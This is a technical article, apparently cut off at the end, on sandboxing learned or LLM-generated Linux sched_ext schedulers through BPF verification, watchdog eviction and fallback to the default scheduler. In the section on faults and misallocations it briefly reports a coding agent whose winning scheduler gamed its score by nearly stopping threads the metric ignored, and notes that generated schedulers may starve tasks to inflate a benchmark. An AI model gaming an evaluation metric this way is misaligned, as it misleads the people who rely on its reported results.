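# Sandboxing learned control policies with automatic fallback to a safe default scheduler

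## What is a learned scheduler, and what does it mean to sandbox one?

A scheduler is the part of an operating system that decides which task runs on which processor, and for how long. A task is a single thread of execution, such as one worker of a web server. Machines often have more tasks ready to run than processors, so the scheduler has to choose among them many times a second, using a rule called a policy. In a learned scheduler, the policy comes from training, automated search or a language model. Sandboxing such a policy means letting it make the decisions while trusted code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, limits the damage it can do. The kernel checks the policy before loading it and monitors the system while it runs. If the policy fails, the kernel removes it and returns the machine to an ordinary scheduler.

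Most of the work on the subject concerns Linux. *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces how slowly Linux's default scheduler has changed. From 2007 the default was the Completely Fair Scheduler (CFS), which kept a weighted count of the processor time each task had received and always ran the task with the lowest count. Late in 2023 Linux 6.6 replaced it with EEVDF (Earliest Eligible Virtual Deadline First), which is still the default. EEVDF keeps a similar count but also gives each task a deadline, which depends on the task's weight and on its time slice (how long it may run before the scheduler chooses again). It runs the task with the earliest deadline among those that have not yet had more than their share of processor time. A newer part of the kernel, sched_ext, allows other policies to replace EEVDF while the machine is running. These policies are loaded as BPF programs,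 which are small programs that the kernel checks and then runs inside itself.

### Policy and mechanism

A scheduling policy can be replaced because choosing a task is separate from switching a processor to it. The switching is called mechanism, and it involves saving one task's state, restoring another's and tracking which tasks are ready. Hydra, a kernel built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s for a machine of up to 16 minicomputers, made this separation a founding principle in order to make experiments easier. *The Hydra System*, a textbook chapter on the design, explains that trying out a new subsystem on a traditional machine meant altering privileged code, where any error could bring down the whole system. Hydra's kernel therefore kept the low-level dispatching and left scheduling policy to procedures outside it, possibly several at once. Wulf (1981), in *HYDRA Cmmp An Experimental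 Computer System*, describes a kernel that supplies protection and "avoids arbitrary policy decisions". Levin and colleagues (1975) allowed one exception, keeping some policy in the kernel to settle conflicting requests for physical resources, but only as far as fairness required.

Later systems moved the replaceable policy back into the kernel. Candea and Jones's *Vassal* modified Windows NT 4.0 so that applications could load scheduling policies into the kernel alongside the standard scheduler, and unload them again. Linux's sched_ext also runs its policies in the kernel, so the kernel has to examine their code first. Unlike in Hydra, fairness under sched_ext depends mostly on the policy in charge. The framework's own default policy runs tasks in order of arrival from one queue, 20 milliseconds at a time, and does not try to even out their shares.

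### Three kinds of learned policy

The most literal kind of learned scheduler consults a model at each decision. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Reconfigurable Kernel Datapaths with Learned Optimizations*, did this for one decision in CFS, whether to move a task from one processor to another to balance the load. Their small neural network agreed with the CFS rule about 99 per cent of the time, but it did not make programs faster. One benchmark took 19.01 seconds with the full model and 18.68 with plain Linux, and a leaner model with two inputs removed most of that difference. This is roughly what one should expect, because a model trained to imitate the existing rule can at best match it, and running the model takes extra time. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence in the Low-Level Realm* (2021), describes another network inside the Linux load balancer, with no noticeable difference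 from the original scheduler. Kahu (2025), in *KernelOracle*, trained a recurrent network to forecast which task CFS would pick next, and discussed how such a predictor might be added to the kernel. Qiu and colleagues put the time available at microseconds per scheduling decision, in a kernel that by default does not allow floating-point arithmetic.

A tuner avoids that budget by leaving scheduling decisions to an existing scheduler and adjusting its parameters, such as the length of a time slice. *TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke et al., 2026) uses a language model to adjust up to 41 Linux parameters over seconds to minutes, and checks that every proposed change is valid. *TuneAgent* (Lin, Lin et al., 2025) instead trains a kernel tuner by reinforcement learning. A tuner can only select among behaviours that the underlying scheduler already has.

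The remaining kind of learned scheduler is a whole scheduling program written by a language model or an automated search. Zhang and colleagues generate complete sched_ext schedulers this way. Once loaded, such a program can run without a model, so the learning adds no overhead to each scheduling decision, but writing a whole scheduler leaves far more room for error than tuning one. It is also difficult. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) reports that a naive attempt took 33 minutes and cost $6 to produce a basic scheduler, which often made performance worse.

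Some schedulers combine these categories. In *Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote one sched_ext policy with adjustable parameters and a small conventional tuner that resets them every two seconds. The kernel runs the same checks on a BPF program whether an engineer or a language model wrote it.

### Why anyone wants this, and why kernel developers hesitate

Fixed heuristics fit some workloads badly, sometimes extremely so. Sysman and colleagues ran four workloads on 11 hardware threads under EEVDF and four sched_ext policies. One of those policies, "long-slice", gives every task a 20-millisecond slice and never lets a newly woken task move ahead of waiting ones. Another, "wake-boost", uses 5-millisecond slices and lets a newly woken task move ahead of up to 16 milliseconds of waiting work. The latency figures are p99, the response time that 99 per cent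 of requests do not exceed, and every figure is the median of three runs.

| Workload | EEVDF | Long-slice | Wake-boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch threads with short-running threads (batch throughput, thousands per second) | 7.6 | 14.3 | 4.5 |
| Database sharing processors with batch threads (p99, ms) | 17.9 | 4,437 | 4.3 |
| Same database alone (p99, ms) | 8.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Search engine alone (p99, ms) | 57.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |

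Long-slice nearly doubles batch throughput, but the shared database falls seconds behind because its processes queue behind batch work. Wake-boost has the opposite effect. This is good evidence against using a single policy for everything, but weaker evidence for learning, because an engineer who knew the workload could pick the right settings by hand. The argument for automation is that there are many workloads, and they change while they run.

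The Learning-Directed Operating System project, a collaboration of four American universities, starts from the same complaint and goes further. *LDOS*, the project team's article for ACM SIGOPS, describes three flaws in present operating systems: policies follow fixed logic with old assumptions built in, the policies of different subsystems do not coordinate, and policy and mechanism are so entangled that useful data stays scattered through the kernel. For example, the Linux processor scheduler does not use measurements from the network or storage code. The article also describes a household robot whose navigation program works reliably alone. When an object detector starts running alongside it, the operating system misses the navigation controller's deadlines and the controller fails, even though the hardware has spare capacity. The team wants to train policies offline, load them into a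 running kernel without a reboot, and retrain them when they stop meeting applications' needs.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects practitioners' reasons for being reluctant to use learned policies. Training minimises a statistical loss, and it is hard to write every bad system state into a loss function, so a policy that does well on average may still make a disastrous choice on some input. Models are also opaque. A developer may be unable to explain a particular choice or recreate the conditions on a live machine, and a hostile application might learn to manipulate the model to harm other applications. Inference takes time and memory, and gathering the inputs requires adding instrumentation throughout the kernel. The LDOS team adds that a wrong decision deep in the kernel can be hard to detect, unlike a chatbot's wrong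 answer, which a person can often spot.

Saxena and colleagues also concede that hand-written heuristics fail. Linux, for example, has left processors idle while tasks were ready to run. They compare the stricter standard for learned policies to the one people apply to driverless cars. The objection, then, is more that nobody can predict where learned policies will do badly than that they do worse. A sandbox can answer this objection without explaining the policy, because it is meant to reduce the need for an explanation.

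### The sandbox and what it rests on

Sandboxing a learned scheduler takes four steps. When the policy is loaded, a kernel component called the verifier analyses it and rejects any program it cannot show to be safe. While the policy runs, the kernel tracks errors and how long ready tasks have been waiting. If something goes wrong, the policy is forcibly removed, which is called eviction. The default scheduler then takes over the tasks, which is called fallback.

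Scheduling suits this design unusually well. Saxena and colleagues point out that most operating-system policies depend on little history, so an old policy can often start making decisions at once. The kernel owns the tasks, so they survive when the policy is removed. But fallback does not undo the harm. Liargkovas and colleagues found that a running service can stay degraded after a bad setting is removed, because of the work that queued up while it was in place.

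The policy itself, and whatever produced it, need not be trustworthy. Five other things must be:

- The kernel, because it carries out the loading, the switching between tasks and the eviction.
- The verifier, because a harmful program that it wrongly accepts runs inside the kernel.
- The monitor, which has to keep working when the policy is handing out processor time badly or not at all, and has to measure something that reveals the failure.
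- The default scheduler, which must cope with the workload it inherits. For the search engine in the table, a return to EEVDF would raise p99 latency from about 15 milliseconds to 57.
- Whoever may load policies. A person with that permission can install a policy that favours their own job, or reload one that the kernel has just evicted.

Designs differ on the last of these. Qiu and colleagues assume that policies come from trusted users or administrators. They contrast this with BPF, which treats the code it receives as untrusted.

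### Faults, stalls and misallocations

Policies fail in three ways. A fault is an illegal operation, such as touching forbidden memory or naming a processor that does not exist. A stall occurs when a runnable task goes longer than a set limit without running. A misallocation occurs when every task still runs, but processor time or placement is wasteful or unfair. The properties that Saxena and colleagues want a kernel to monitor include counterparts to all three: whether outputs are legal, whether any ready task starves for more than 100 milliseconds, and whether decisions are fair and of good quality.

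In practice, faults, stalls and misallocations differ in the evidence needed to establish them. One bad operation is enough to show a fault, and one task's waiting time is enough to show a stall. Showing a misallocation requires comparing what happened with what a better policy would have done, or with a standard of fair treatment that a person has written down.

A hypothetical server has eight processors, numbered 0 to 7, and runs two workloads. A web service with 16 threads receives 1,000 requests a second, each needing 2 milliseconds of processor time, so it needs two processors' worth of time. A batch job has eight threads that never sleep and can use all the remaining time, ideally six processors' worth. Someone then loads a learned scheduling policy onto the server.

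Suppose the policy miscounts and sends a web thread to processor 8, which does not exist. This is a fault, because the kernel cannot carry out the instruction.

Suppose instead that it uses only legal operations but places one web thread in a queue from which no processor ever takes work. The other 23 threads carry on, but this one is ready and never runs, so any request it was handling hangs. The thread has stalled once its wait exceeds the limit.

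Now suppose the policy confines all 16 web threads to processor 0 and gives the other seven processors to the batch job. Processor 0 can serve 500 requests a second, but 1,000 arrive. The backlog grows by 500 every second, so after ten seconds 5,000 requests are waiting and a new arrival will wait ten seconds. Yet no thread is starving. If the 16 threads take turns of 2 milliseconds, each waits only 30 milliseconds between turns. The requests wait in the service's own queue, which is not part of the kernel's record of waiting tasks. All eight processors are busy. This is a misallocation, and neither a check for illegal operations nor a limit on how long threads wait would catch it.

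Whether a delay counts as a stall or a misallocation depends on the time limit. If the limit is ten seconds, a policy that runs a thread briefly once every nine seconds misallocates CPU time but never stalls the thread. Zhang and colleagues warn that generated schedulers may starve background tasks to speed up the one program being measured, until the misallocation becomes a stall and sched_ext intervenes.

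The same masking occurs in real systems. Liargkovas and colleagues watched MLOS, a conventional tuner, adjust eight parameters for a cache service under heavy load. Within 25 seconds it had combined settings that were each permissible alone, including a 50-millisecond time slice. Throughput fell by only 7 or 8 per cent, while p99 latency rose from 1.4 milliseconds to more than 60. Sysman and colleagues had a coding agent write a scheduler offline and rated each attempt by its average improvement over EEVDF. The winning policy averaged 3.23 times better than EEVDF, against 2.75 for their own design. On the batch workload, it improved its score by nearly stopping the short-running threads, whose progress was not included in the metric. On the invented server, a score based on batch throughput alone would also favour the bad policy, because the batch job gets seven processors instead of the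 six it should have.

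## What does the kernel check before it loads a policy?

A sched_ext policy reaches the kernel as bytecode, a list of instructions for a simple virtual machine with eleven 64-bit registers. The kernel's verifier analyses the bytecode without running it. If the verifier accepts the program, the kernel's just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into machine code. That code runs inside the kernel with nothing isolating it from the kernel's own memory, so the verifier has to rule out dangerous behaviour in advance.

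### Following every path

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes a two-step analysis. The verifier first checks control flow, the order in which instructions can follow one another, and rejects any program with unreachable instructions. *SafeBPF* (2024) explains that it also rejects unbounded loops and jumps outside the program. The verifier then simulates the program from the first instruction, following both outcomes of each branch unless only one is possible.

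During the simulation, the verifier keeps a record for each register and stack slot. The record includes a type, which shows whether the contents are unwritten, an ordinary number, or a pointer to a particular kind of memory. Adding two pointers gives an ordinary number, which the verifier won't let the program use as an address. It also rejects reads from registers that the program has not written. A sample scheduler in the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* page sets a variable to `false` before passing it to a kernel function, with a comment that the verifier would otherwise reject the program.

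For numbers, the verifier also records the possible values. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) lists five descriptions per register. Four are ranges, which give the minimum and maximum when the full 64 bits or the lower 32 are read as a signed or unsigned number. The fifth, called a tristate number, marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown, so 01x0 stands for 4 or 6. The verifier updates the ranges after arithmetic, so adding 10 to a value between 2 and 6 gives a range of 12 to 16. It also narrows them after comparisons. After a test for "greater than 8", it continues with a minimum of 9 on one branch and a maximum of 8 on the other.

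The verifier uses these records to check each memory access and kernel call in the program. A read or write must go through a valid pointer and stay within the bounds of the object. A call must name a function that this kind of program may use and pass arguments of the right types. Some kernel functions return a pointer that may be null, and the program must test for null before using it. If a function returns a counted reference to a kernel object, the program must release it before ending.

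### An array access, rejected and then accepted

On the hypothetical server with eight processors, the policy might count how often tasks wake on each one. It would keep eight 8-byte counters, 64 bytes in all. The kernel passes the policy `prev_cpu`, the number of the processor the task last used.

```c
u64 wakeups[8];

u32 cpu = prev_cpu;
wakeups[cpu] += 1;            /* rejected */
```

On this machine the number is always between 0 and 7, but nothing in the bytecode establishes that. One comparison does:

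```c
u32 cpu = prev_cpu;
if (cpu >= 8)
        return prev_cpu;
wakeups[cpu] += 1;            /* accepted */
```

| Point in the program | Possible values of `cpu` | Bytes the access could reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access without the check | 0 to 4,294,967,295 | 0 to about 34 billion | Rejected |
| Inside the `if` | 8 to 4,294,967,295 | None, because the function returns | Accepted |
| Access after the check | 0 to 7 | 0 to 63 | Accepted |

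If `cpu` were signed, the same comparison would not rule out negative values, so the verifier would still reject the access.

The check protects the array but does not ensure that the scheduling decision is valid. If the policy tries to run a task on an invalid processor, such as processor 8, the verifier still accepts the policy because the processor number has the right type. The kernel has to handle the error at run time.

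### Keeping the analysis finite

The number of paths can double at every branch, so twenty branches in a row can produce more than a million. The verifier prunes paths to avoid simulating them all. When the simulation returns to an instruction it has already passed, the verifier compares the current record with earlier ones from paths it accepted. If an earlier record allowed everything the current one allows, the rest of the path cannot contain a new danger, so the verifier skips it. The comparison ignores registers and stack slots that the rest of the program never reads.

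The kernel also limits a program's length. *SafeBPF* gives the limit as 4,096 instructions for programs from unprivileged users and one million for programs from privileged ones. The verifier also limits the total number of instructions it will check across all paths, so a short program with too many branches can fail. These limits guarantee that each call to an accepted program ends. They are set in instructions rather than microseconds, so an accepted program can still be far too slow for a scheduler.

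### A scheduler is a table of callbacks

A sched_ext scheduler consists of several BPF programs. The Linux kernel documentation describes a table, `sched_ext_ops`, with a slot for each point at which the kernel consults the policy. These functions are called callbacks, because the kernel calls them rather than the other way round. The ones that matter most are:

- `select_cpu`, which the kernel calls when a task wakes, to get a suggestion for a processor.
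- `enqueue`, which it calls when a task is ready to run and needs a place to wait.
- `dispatch`, which it calls when a processor has run out of tasks.

The kernel uses other callbacks to notify the policy when a task starts, stops or changes priority. Only the scheduler's name is required in the table, and the kernel uses default behaviour for any missing callback. The table's contents can change without warning between kernel versions, so a policy that loads today may need changes after an upgrade.

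Tasks wait in dispatch queues. Each processor has a local queue and runs tasks only from there. When the local queue is empty, the processor checks a global queue and then calls `dispatch`. The `enqueue` callback can put a task straight into one of these queues or keep it in the policy's own data structures until `dispatch` fetches it.

The verifier checks each callback separately and does not check that `dispatch` ever fetches the tasks that `enqueue` has stored. This omission accounts for most of the difference between a safe scheduler and a working one.

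### What acceptance establishes

For any single call to any one callback, acceptance establishes the following, provided that the verifier itself is correct:

- The call touches only memory that the rules for its program type allow.
- The call ends.
- The call uses kernel functions correctly, with arguments of the right types, null tests where they are needed, and every reference released.

It does not establish that tasks run, because that depends on what many calls to different callbacks do together. Nor does it establish that shares are fair or that the policy improves anything, because nobody gives the verifier a standard for either. (Some researchers do try to prove such properties of schedulers, by other means.)

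The following scheduler satisfies all the checks and runs nothing:

```c
s32 BPF_STRUCT_OPS(nothing_select_cpu, struct task_struct *p,
                   s32 prev_cpu, u64 wake_flags)
{
        return prev_cpu;      /* suggest a processor, queue nothing */
}

void BPF_STRUCT_OPS(nothing_enqueue, struct task_struct *p, u64 enq_flags)
{
        /* accept the task and put it nowhere */
}

SEC(".struct_ops")
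struct sched_ext_ops nothing_ops = {
        .select_cpu = (void *)nothing_select_cpu,
        .enqueue    = (void *)nothing_enqueue,
        .flags      = SCX_OPS_ENQ_LAST | SCX_OPS_ENQ_EXITING |
                      SCX_OPS_ENQ_MIGRATION_DISABLED,
        .name       = "nothing",
};
```

When a task wakes, `select_cpu` suggests its old processor and `enqueue` returns without inserting the task anywhere. The kernel then treats the task as held by the policy for later. The processor's local queue and the global queue are both empty, and the policy has no `dispatch` callback, so the processor goes idle. Tasks that were already on a processor when the policy took over can finish their time slices, but after that no task managed by the policy runs until the watchdog detects the waiting tasks and the kernel evicts the policy. The verifier accepts this policy because neither function reads memory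 it should not, loops, or calls the kernel.

The example scheduler has to override several defaults to keep all its tasks from running. The default `select_cpu` puts a waking task directly on an idle processor, so the example replaces it. The flags turn off three other cases in which the kernel would run a task without calling `enqueue`: the last runnable task on a processor, a task that is exiting, and a task that temporarily cannot move between processors. If the example had kept these defaults, some tasks would have run and others would have waited forever, which would be harder to diagnose.

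The kernel will also load a policy that allocates processors badly. For example, the Linux source tree includes a scheduler called `scx_cpu0`, which puts all tasks in one queue and runs them only on processor 0, however many processors the machine has. The developers wrote it to test the kernel's recovery code.

A program that the verifier accepts can still contain serious mistakes, even in how it handles memory. *Heimdall* (2026), which uses a language model to rewrite BPF programs in Rust, describes nine classes of bug in programs that the Linux 6.8 verifier accepts. In one, a program fills part of a buffer and then sends out all of it, including leftover values that look like kernel addresses. The verifier permits this for privileged tracing programs. In another, a program ignores a kernel function's report of failure and uses the buffer anyway, which the verifier allows because the buffer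 is still accessible memory. *Heimdall* found nine such bugs in real software, and developers have acknowledged and fixed eight.

### Bugs in the verifier and around it

The Linux kernel documentation states that "system integrity is maintained no matter what the BPF scheduler does". That guarantee depends on the verifier, the JIT compiler and the supporting kernel functions being correct. In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected 2,766 BPF vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025, using kernel bug-fix commits, public vulnerability records, and reports from syzbot, a service that tests the kernel automatically. They attribute 520 to the verifier, 222 to the JIT compiler and 1,851 to the code that supports BPF programs while they run.

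About 88 per cent of the entries come from fixing commits and only 197 from public vulnerability records, so the total probably includes many bugs that nobody has shown to be exploitable. The proportions are still informative. Two thirds of the entries concern code used after verification, so even a flawless verifier would not prevent most of these bugs.

Chen and colleagues also read a sample of 642 entries by hand and classified 114 as verifier errors. Of these, 30 were errors in tracking numbers, 29 in tracking pointers and types, 21 in merging, pruning or patching, and 14 in modelling what kernel functions do. The remaining 20 were other implementation mistakes.

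One of their examples, CVE-2022-23222, came from a small omission. The verifier blocked arithmetic on a list of possibly-null pointer types. Linux 5.8 introduced a new type of this kind, but the developers did not add it to the list. An attacker could therefore copy such a pointer, add 1 to the copy, and then test the original for null. On the null branch, the verifier recorded both registers as 0, although the copy held 1. The attacker could then multiply the copy by any number, and the register would hold that number while the verifier still recorded it as 0. This difference let the attacker read and write arbitrary kernel memory.

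Automated testing has had limited success in finding such bugs. Fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of generated inputs, is hard here because the verifier rejects most random programs. *BRF* (2023) reports that in 48-hour sessions with Syzkaller, the standard kernel fuzzer, only 19.5 per cent of attempts to load a program passed the verifier. When Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller for 72 hours on Linux 5.10, it reached code in all the main components but mostly found a few kinds of runtime failure. Google's fuzzer Buzzer targets the verifier directly, but *BeePL* (2025) argues that generated programs seldom exercise the verifier's more complicated reasoning and so mostly uncover simple memory errors.

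Agni, a formal verification framework, proves that the verifier's arithmetic and comparison rules are sound, meaning that the set of values the verifier tracks for a register includes every value the register could hold. According to Vishwanathan and colleagues, the proofs extend to Linux 7.1-rc1 and hold for all inputs rather than a sample. But they cover only how the verifier tracks numbers, and errors there made up about a quarter of the verifier bugs that Chen and colleagues sampled. Such proofs could not have caught CVE-2022-23222, which was a fault in the verifier's rules for pointers.

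Pruning is a particular worry because a mistaken match makes the verifier skip a path that it should have checked. Developers also keep rewriting the pruning code. A timeline in the Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025) dates the first version to September 2014, three days after the verifier itself, and lists major changes in 2017 and 2019 and two more in 2025. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) gives the verifier's size and frequent changes as reasons why it is becoming harder to keep correct.

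Kernel developers have mostly responded by fixing bugs one at a time. They have also disabled BPF for unprivileged users by default, largely because of attacks that exploit processor hardware. Someone who can replace the system's scheduler already has extensive control of the machine, so for schedulers the verifier mainly serves to catch mistakes. An attack like the one above needs a carefully contrived program, which a learned policy is unlikely to produce by accident. This supports moderate confidence in the verifier here, but a generator that searches for weaknesses could still get past it.

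### When the verifier rejects a safe program

The verifier must sometimes reject safe programs, because it works with approximations. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes two stack traces one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first write takes up n bytes, where n is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte n and may use the remaining 800 − n bytes, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier tracks the second write's starting point and length separately, each as a number from 0 to 800, without recording that one depends on the other. It adds the two maximums, gets 1,600, and rejects the program.

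When the verifier rejects correct code, programmers rearrange the code to get it accepted. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 commits of this sort in three widely used BPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran. In 27 of them, the developers split up a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits. Another project, BMC, had to divide its code into seven programs. Many programs pass only when compiled at one optimisation level, because the verifier relies on the bytecode patterns which that level produces. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) finds that the final error message marks where the verifier stopped, which can be far from where it lost the information it needed. This is a problem for programmers and for language models that revise code in response to the messages.

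Another cause of false rejections remained for years despite the proofs of soundness. Suppose a register holds 15, and the verifier has recorded its bit pattern as 1111 but its range only as 0 to 15. The program then tests whether the register is at most 10. This test always fails, but an older verifier checked only the range, so it treated the branch as possible and narrowed the range to 0–10. When it reconciled this range with the bit pattern, it raised the minimum to 15, which left an impossible range from 15 to 10. The verifier then discarded everything it had recorded about the number and continued down a path that no execution could take, where it could reject the program for something on that path.

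The proofs missed this because soundness only concerns values that can occur. No values can occur on an impossible branch, so any result there counts as sound. Vishwanathan and colleagues trace more than three years of bug reports and patches to this problem. In one incident, after a machine rebooted, the verifier rejected valid programs from Cilium, which handles networking for container clusters. The rejection cut off connectivity for the entire cluster.

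Their remedy is to test, after each comparison, whether any value still fits all five descriptions, and to abandon the branch if none does. This is difficult because the values that fit a bit pattern can have gaps between them. The pattern x10x stands for 4, 5, 12 and 13. Its smallest and largest values suggest that it overlaps the range 7–9, but the two have no number in common. Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote a function that finds the next number after a given one that fits the pattern. Starting from 7, it gives 12, which is past 9, so the intersection is empty. The complete check added 1.48 per cent to verification time on average. Kernel maintainers have merged the function into Linux and use it to tighten ranges.

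Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, submitted a more ambitious proposal to the kernel developers, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), which moves the difficult reasoning out of the kernel. When the verifier cannot establish that an access is safe, it writes a formula describing the conditions under which the access would be unsafe. An ordinary program outside the kernel tries to prove that the formula can never hold. The kernel checks the proof, which is much easier than finding one, and resumes the analysis. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof takes 33 steps and relies mainly on the fact that n + (800 − n) = 800.

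Proofs from outside the kernel are untrusted, so the safety of this arrangement depends on the kernel's proof checker, about 5,000 lines of C. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some steps accepted whatever conclusion the proof supplied, some algebraic rules were wrong, and some inputs made the checker access memory out of bounds. They demonstrated forged proofs that would let unsafe programs through. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted everything valid that BCF's checker accepted and 16 more, rejected the forgeries, and ran 1.3 times faster overall. Keel still depends on the verifier to write the right formula.

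For a scheduler, rejecting a safe policy does less harm than accepting an unsafe one, because the machine keeps the scheduler it had. The rejection still causes trouble for whoever has to rework the policy, or for an operator who relied on it loading after a reboot.

### Confining a policy with a programming language

A kernel can also leave most of the checking to a compiler. Asterinas is a kernel written in Rust, a language whose "safe" subset rules out invalid memory access. Asterinas' *Safe Policy Injection* describes how the kernel's trusted core switches tasks, while the scheduling policy sits outside the core and may contain only safe Rust. A faulty policy can still schedule tasks badly but cannot corrupt memory.

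The compiler alone can't stop a policy from choosing the same task for two processors at once, because the language allows that choice. Both processors would then use the same kernel stack and overwrite each other's data. To prevent this, the core keeps a flag on every task, which a processor tries to set before switching to the task. If another processor has already set the flag, the first processor waits in a loop until the other has switched away from the task. This prevents the corruption whatever the policy does, but the waiting processor does no useful work.

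Asterinas thus gives much the same memory protection as the Linux verifier. It avoids false rejections of the 800-byte kind because Rust can check an array index at run time instead of proving it safe beforehand. It gives less protection against endless loops, which safe Rust allows. *Rex*, which lets developers write Linux extensions in safe Rust, addresses this problem with a small runtime system that enforces termination and guards the stack while the extension runs.

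A language-based design has to trust its compiler, whereas Linux's verifier works with any compiler because it examines the bytecode itself. Cai and colleagues object that using Rust also adds its runtime to the code that must be correct. *BeePL*, a language designed for kernel extensions, assumes that the kernel functions its programs call are correct, as the verifier does. All of these systems would allow a scheduler that never runs any of the tasks it accepts.

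## How does the kernel remove a misbehaving policy and restore the default?

The kernel can take tasks back from a bad policy because it keeps its own record of them. *BPF extensible scheduler class*, the source file by Heo and Vernet that implements sched_ext, maintains one list of all tasks, from creation until the kernel frees them, and, for each processor, a list of the tasks ready to run on it. The policy controls neither list, so the kernel can still find a task that the policy has lost.

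### One task's route to a processor

On the hypothetical server with eight processors, a request arrives and wakes one of the web service's 16 threads. The thread then goes through five steps:

1. **Choice of processor.** The kernel calls `select_cpu`, and the policy suggests processor 3. The suggestion also wakes processor 3 if that was idle. The policy can put the thread in a queue at this point, in which case the kernel skips the `enqueue` call in step 3.
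2. **Start of the wait.** The kernel adds the thread to a list of ready tasks and records the time.
3. **Queueing.** The kernel calls `enqueue`, and the policy decides where the thread will wait.
4. **Dispatch.** If processor 3 has run out of queued tasks, the kernel calls `dispatch`, and the policy names one or more tasks and the queues they should go to.
5. **Running.** Processor 3 takes the first thread in its local queue. The kernel removes that thread from the list of ready tasks and runs it until it sleeps or uses up its time slice. If it still has work to do, it goes back to step 2.

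The kernel completes the transfers in step 4 only after `dispatch` has returned. By then, a thread may have left the policy's control and returned to it, or another processor may have claimed it. The kernel therefore assigns a thread a new sequence number each time it is queued, and drops any request with an outdated number. If two processors request the same thread, only the first gets it. A policy that accidentally makes an outdated or duplicate request therefore causes no harm.

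### When a task can be lost

Whether the policy can lose a task depends on where the task is waiting. Processors automatically take tasks from the local and global queues, but not from queues the policy creates. The Linux kernel documentation describes a task in one of these custom queues, or in the policy's own data structures, as being in the policy's custody. Such a task normally runs only if the policy later moves it to a local or global queue.

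Custody also ends if the task's properties, such as its priority or the processors it may use, change while it waits. The kernel then calls the policy's `dequeue` callback so that the policy can update its records, and passes the task to the policy again. It does not do this for a waiting task whose properties stay the same. If a policy keeps waiting tasks in a fixed-size array and ignores the error when the array is full, the next task is in custody but the policy has no record of it.

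A task outside the policy's custody can also wait too long. For instance, a policy may give one task an unlimited time slice while others wait behind it in the same local queue. The watchdog therefore checks all ready tasks, whether in custody or not.

### Which mistakes the kernel tolerates

The kernel corrects some bad decisions and leaves the policy in place, but evicts the policy for others. The counter names below omit their common prefix, `SCX_EV_`.

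| Policy's decision | Kernel's response | Eviction? | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `select_cpu` suggests a processor that the task may not use | Picks a permitted processor | No | `SELECT_CPU_FALLBACK` |
| Dispatch to a processor that has gone offline | Uses the global queue | No | `DISPATCH_LOCAL_DSQ_OFFLINE` |
| Dispatch of a task that belongs to another sched_ext policy | Ignores the request | No | `INSERT_NOT_OWNED` |
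| Task reaches a processor with an empty time slice | Gives it the default slice | No | `REFILL_SLICE_DFL` |
| `select_cpu` names a processor that does not exist | Keeps the previous processor | Yes | None |
| Dispatch to a processor that the task may not use | Uses the global queue | Yes | None |
| Dispatch to a queue that does not exist | Uses the global queue | Yes | None |

The web thread sent to processor 8 in the earlier example falls under the fifth row, so the kernel would evict that policy at once. The first and sixth rows involve the same mistake at different stages. If a task may run only on processors 0 to 3, a policy can suggest processor 5 in `select_cpu` any number of times because the suggestion is not binding, but dispatching the task there is an error. The kernel treats an offline processor more leniently because it may have gone offline after the policy chose it.

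Even when a policy's mistake leads the kernel to remove it, the kernel first puts the task somewhere safe, because the task still has to run during the removal.

Many of the counters record normal operation. In the documentation's sample output for a simple scheduler, the refill counter is at 456,789. Another counter is at 123, the number of times the kernel let a task keep running because no other task was ready, and the rest are zero. Three more counters record how often the kernel has entered bypass mode, how long it has stayed there, and how many tasks it has dispatched while in it.

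The kernel does not evict a policy for high counts alone, so a person or a monitoring program has to read them. This has to happen while the policy is loaded, because the kernel deletes a policy's counter file when it removes the policy.

### What triggers eviction

The kernel removes a policy in any of these cases:

- It detects an error, such as the last three in the table. Others include destroying a queue that still holds tasks and causing a local queue to be refilled over and over without progress. The policy's own code can also report an error and ask for removal.
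- A task stalls, or the watchdog itself does.
- The loader exits. This is the ordinary program that loaded the policy and normally keeps running alongside it.
- An operator presses SysRq-S, a key sequence that the kernel handles directly.
- A processor goes online or offline and the policy has no callback for that event.
- One of the kernel's general lockup detectors finds a processor stuck.

A scheduling policy can trigger the kernel's general-purpose lockup detectors. This could happen if a policy puts an enormous number of tasks, each restricted to particular processors, in one queue and has every processor take tasks from it. The processors then compete for the queue's lock, and each has to search past tasks it isn't allowed to run. Heo and Vernet report that this can freeze some multi-socket machines, such as one with two Intel 8480C chips.

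When a detector finds a lockup, or is close to declaring one, it tries evicting the policy before the kernel does anything more drastic. The policy may not be at fault, since drivers and other kernel code can cause similar symptoms. Evicting it anyway seems sensible, because a mistaken eviction reduces performance somewhat, while a freeze stops everything running on the machine. Since some evictions may be mistaken, anyone using them to score learned policies should check the recorded reason.

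### How the watchdog works

David Vernet's patch to the Linux kernel's *sched_ext* added the watchdog. According to the patch, the most common and critical way for a policy to misbehave is to leave ready tasks waiting too long.

The watchdog measures a task's wait from the time recorded in step 2 of its route until the task starts to run on a processor. Moving the task to another queue or processor or changing its priority does not restart the measurement. The kernel does restart it when preparing a task for a new policy, so that earlier waiting does not count against the new policy. Any run, however short, ends the wait, so a policy can run tasks far too rarely without triggering the watchdog.

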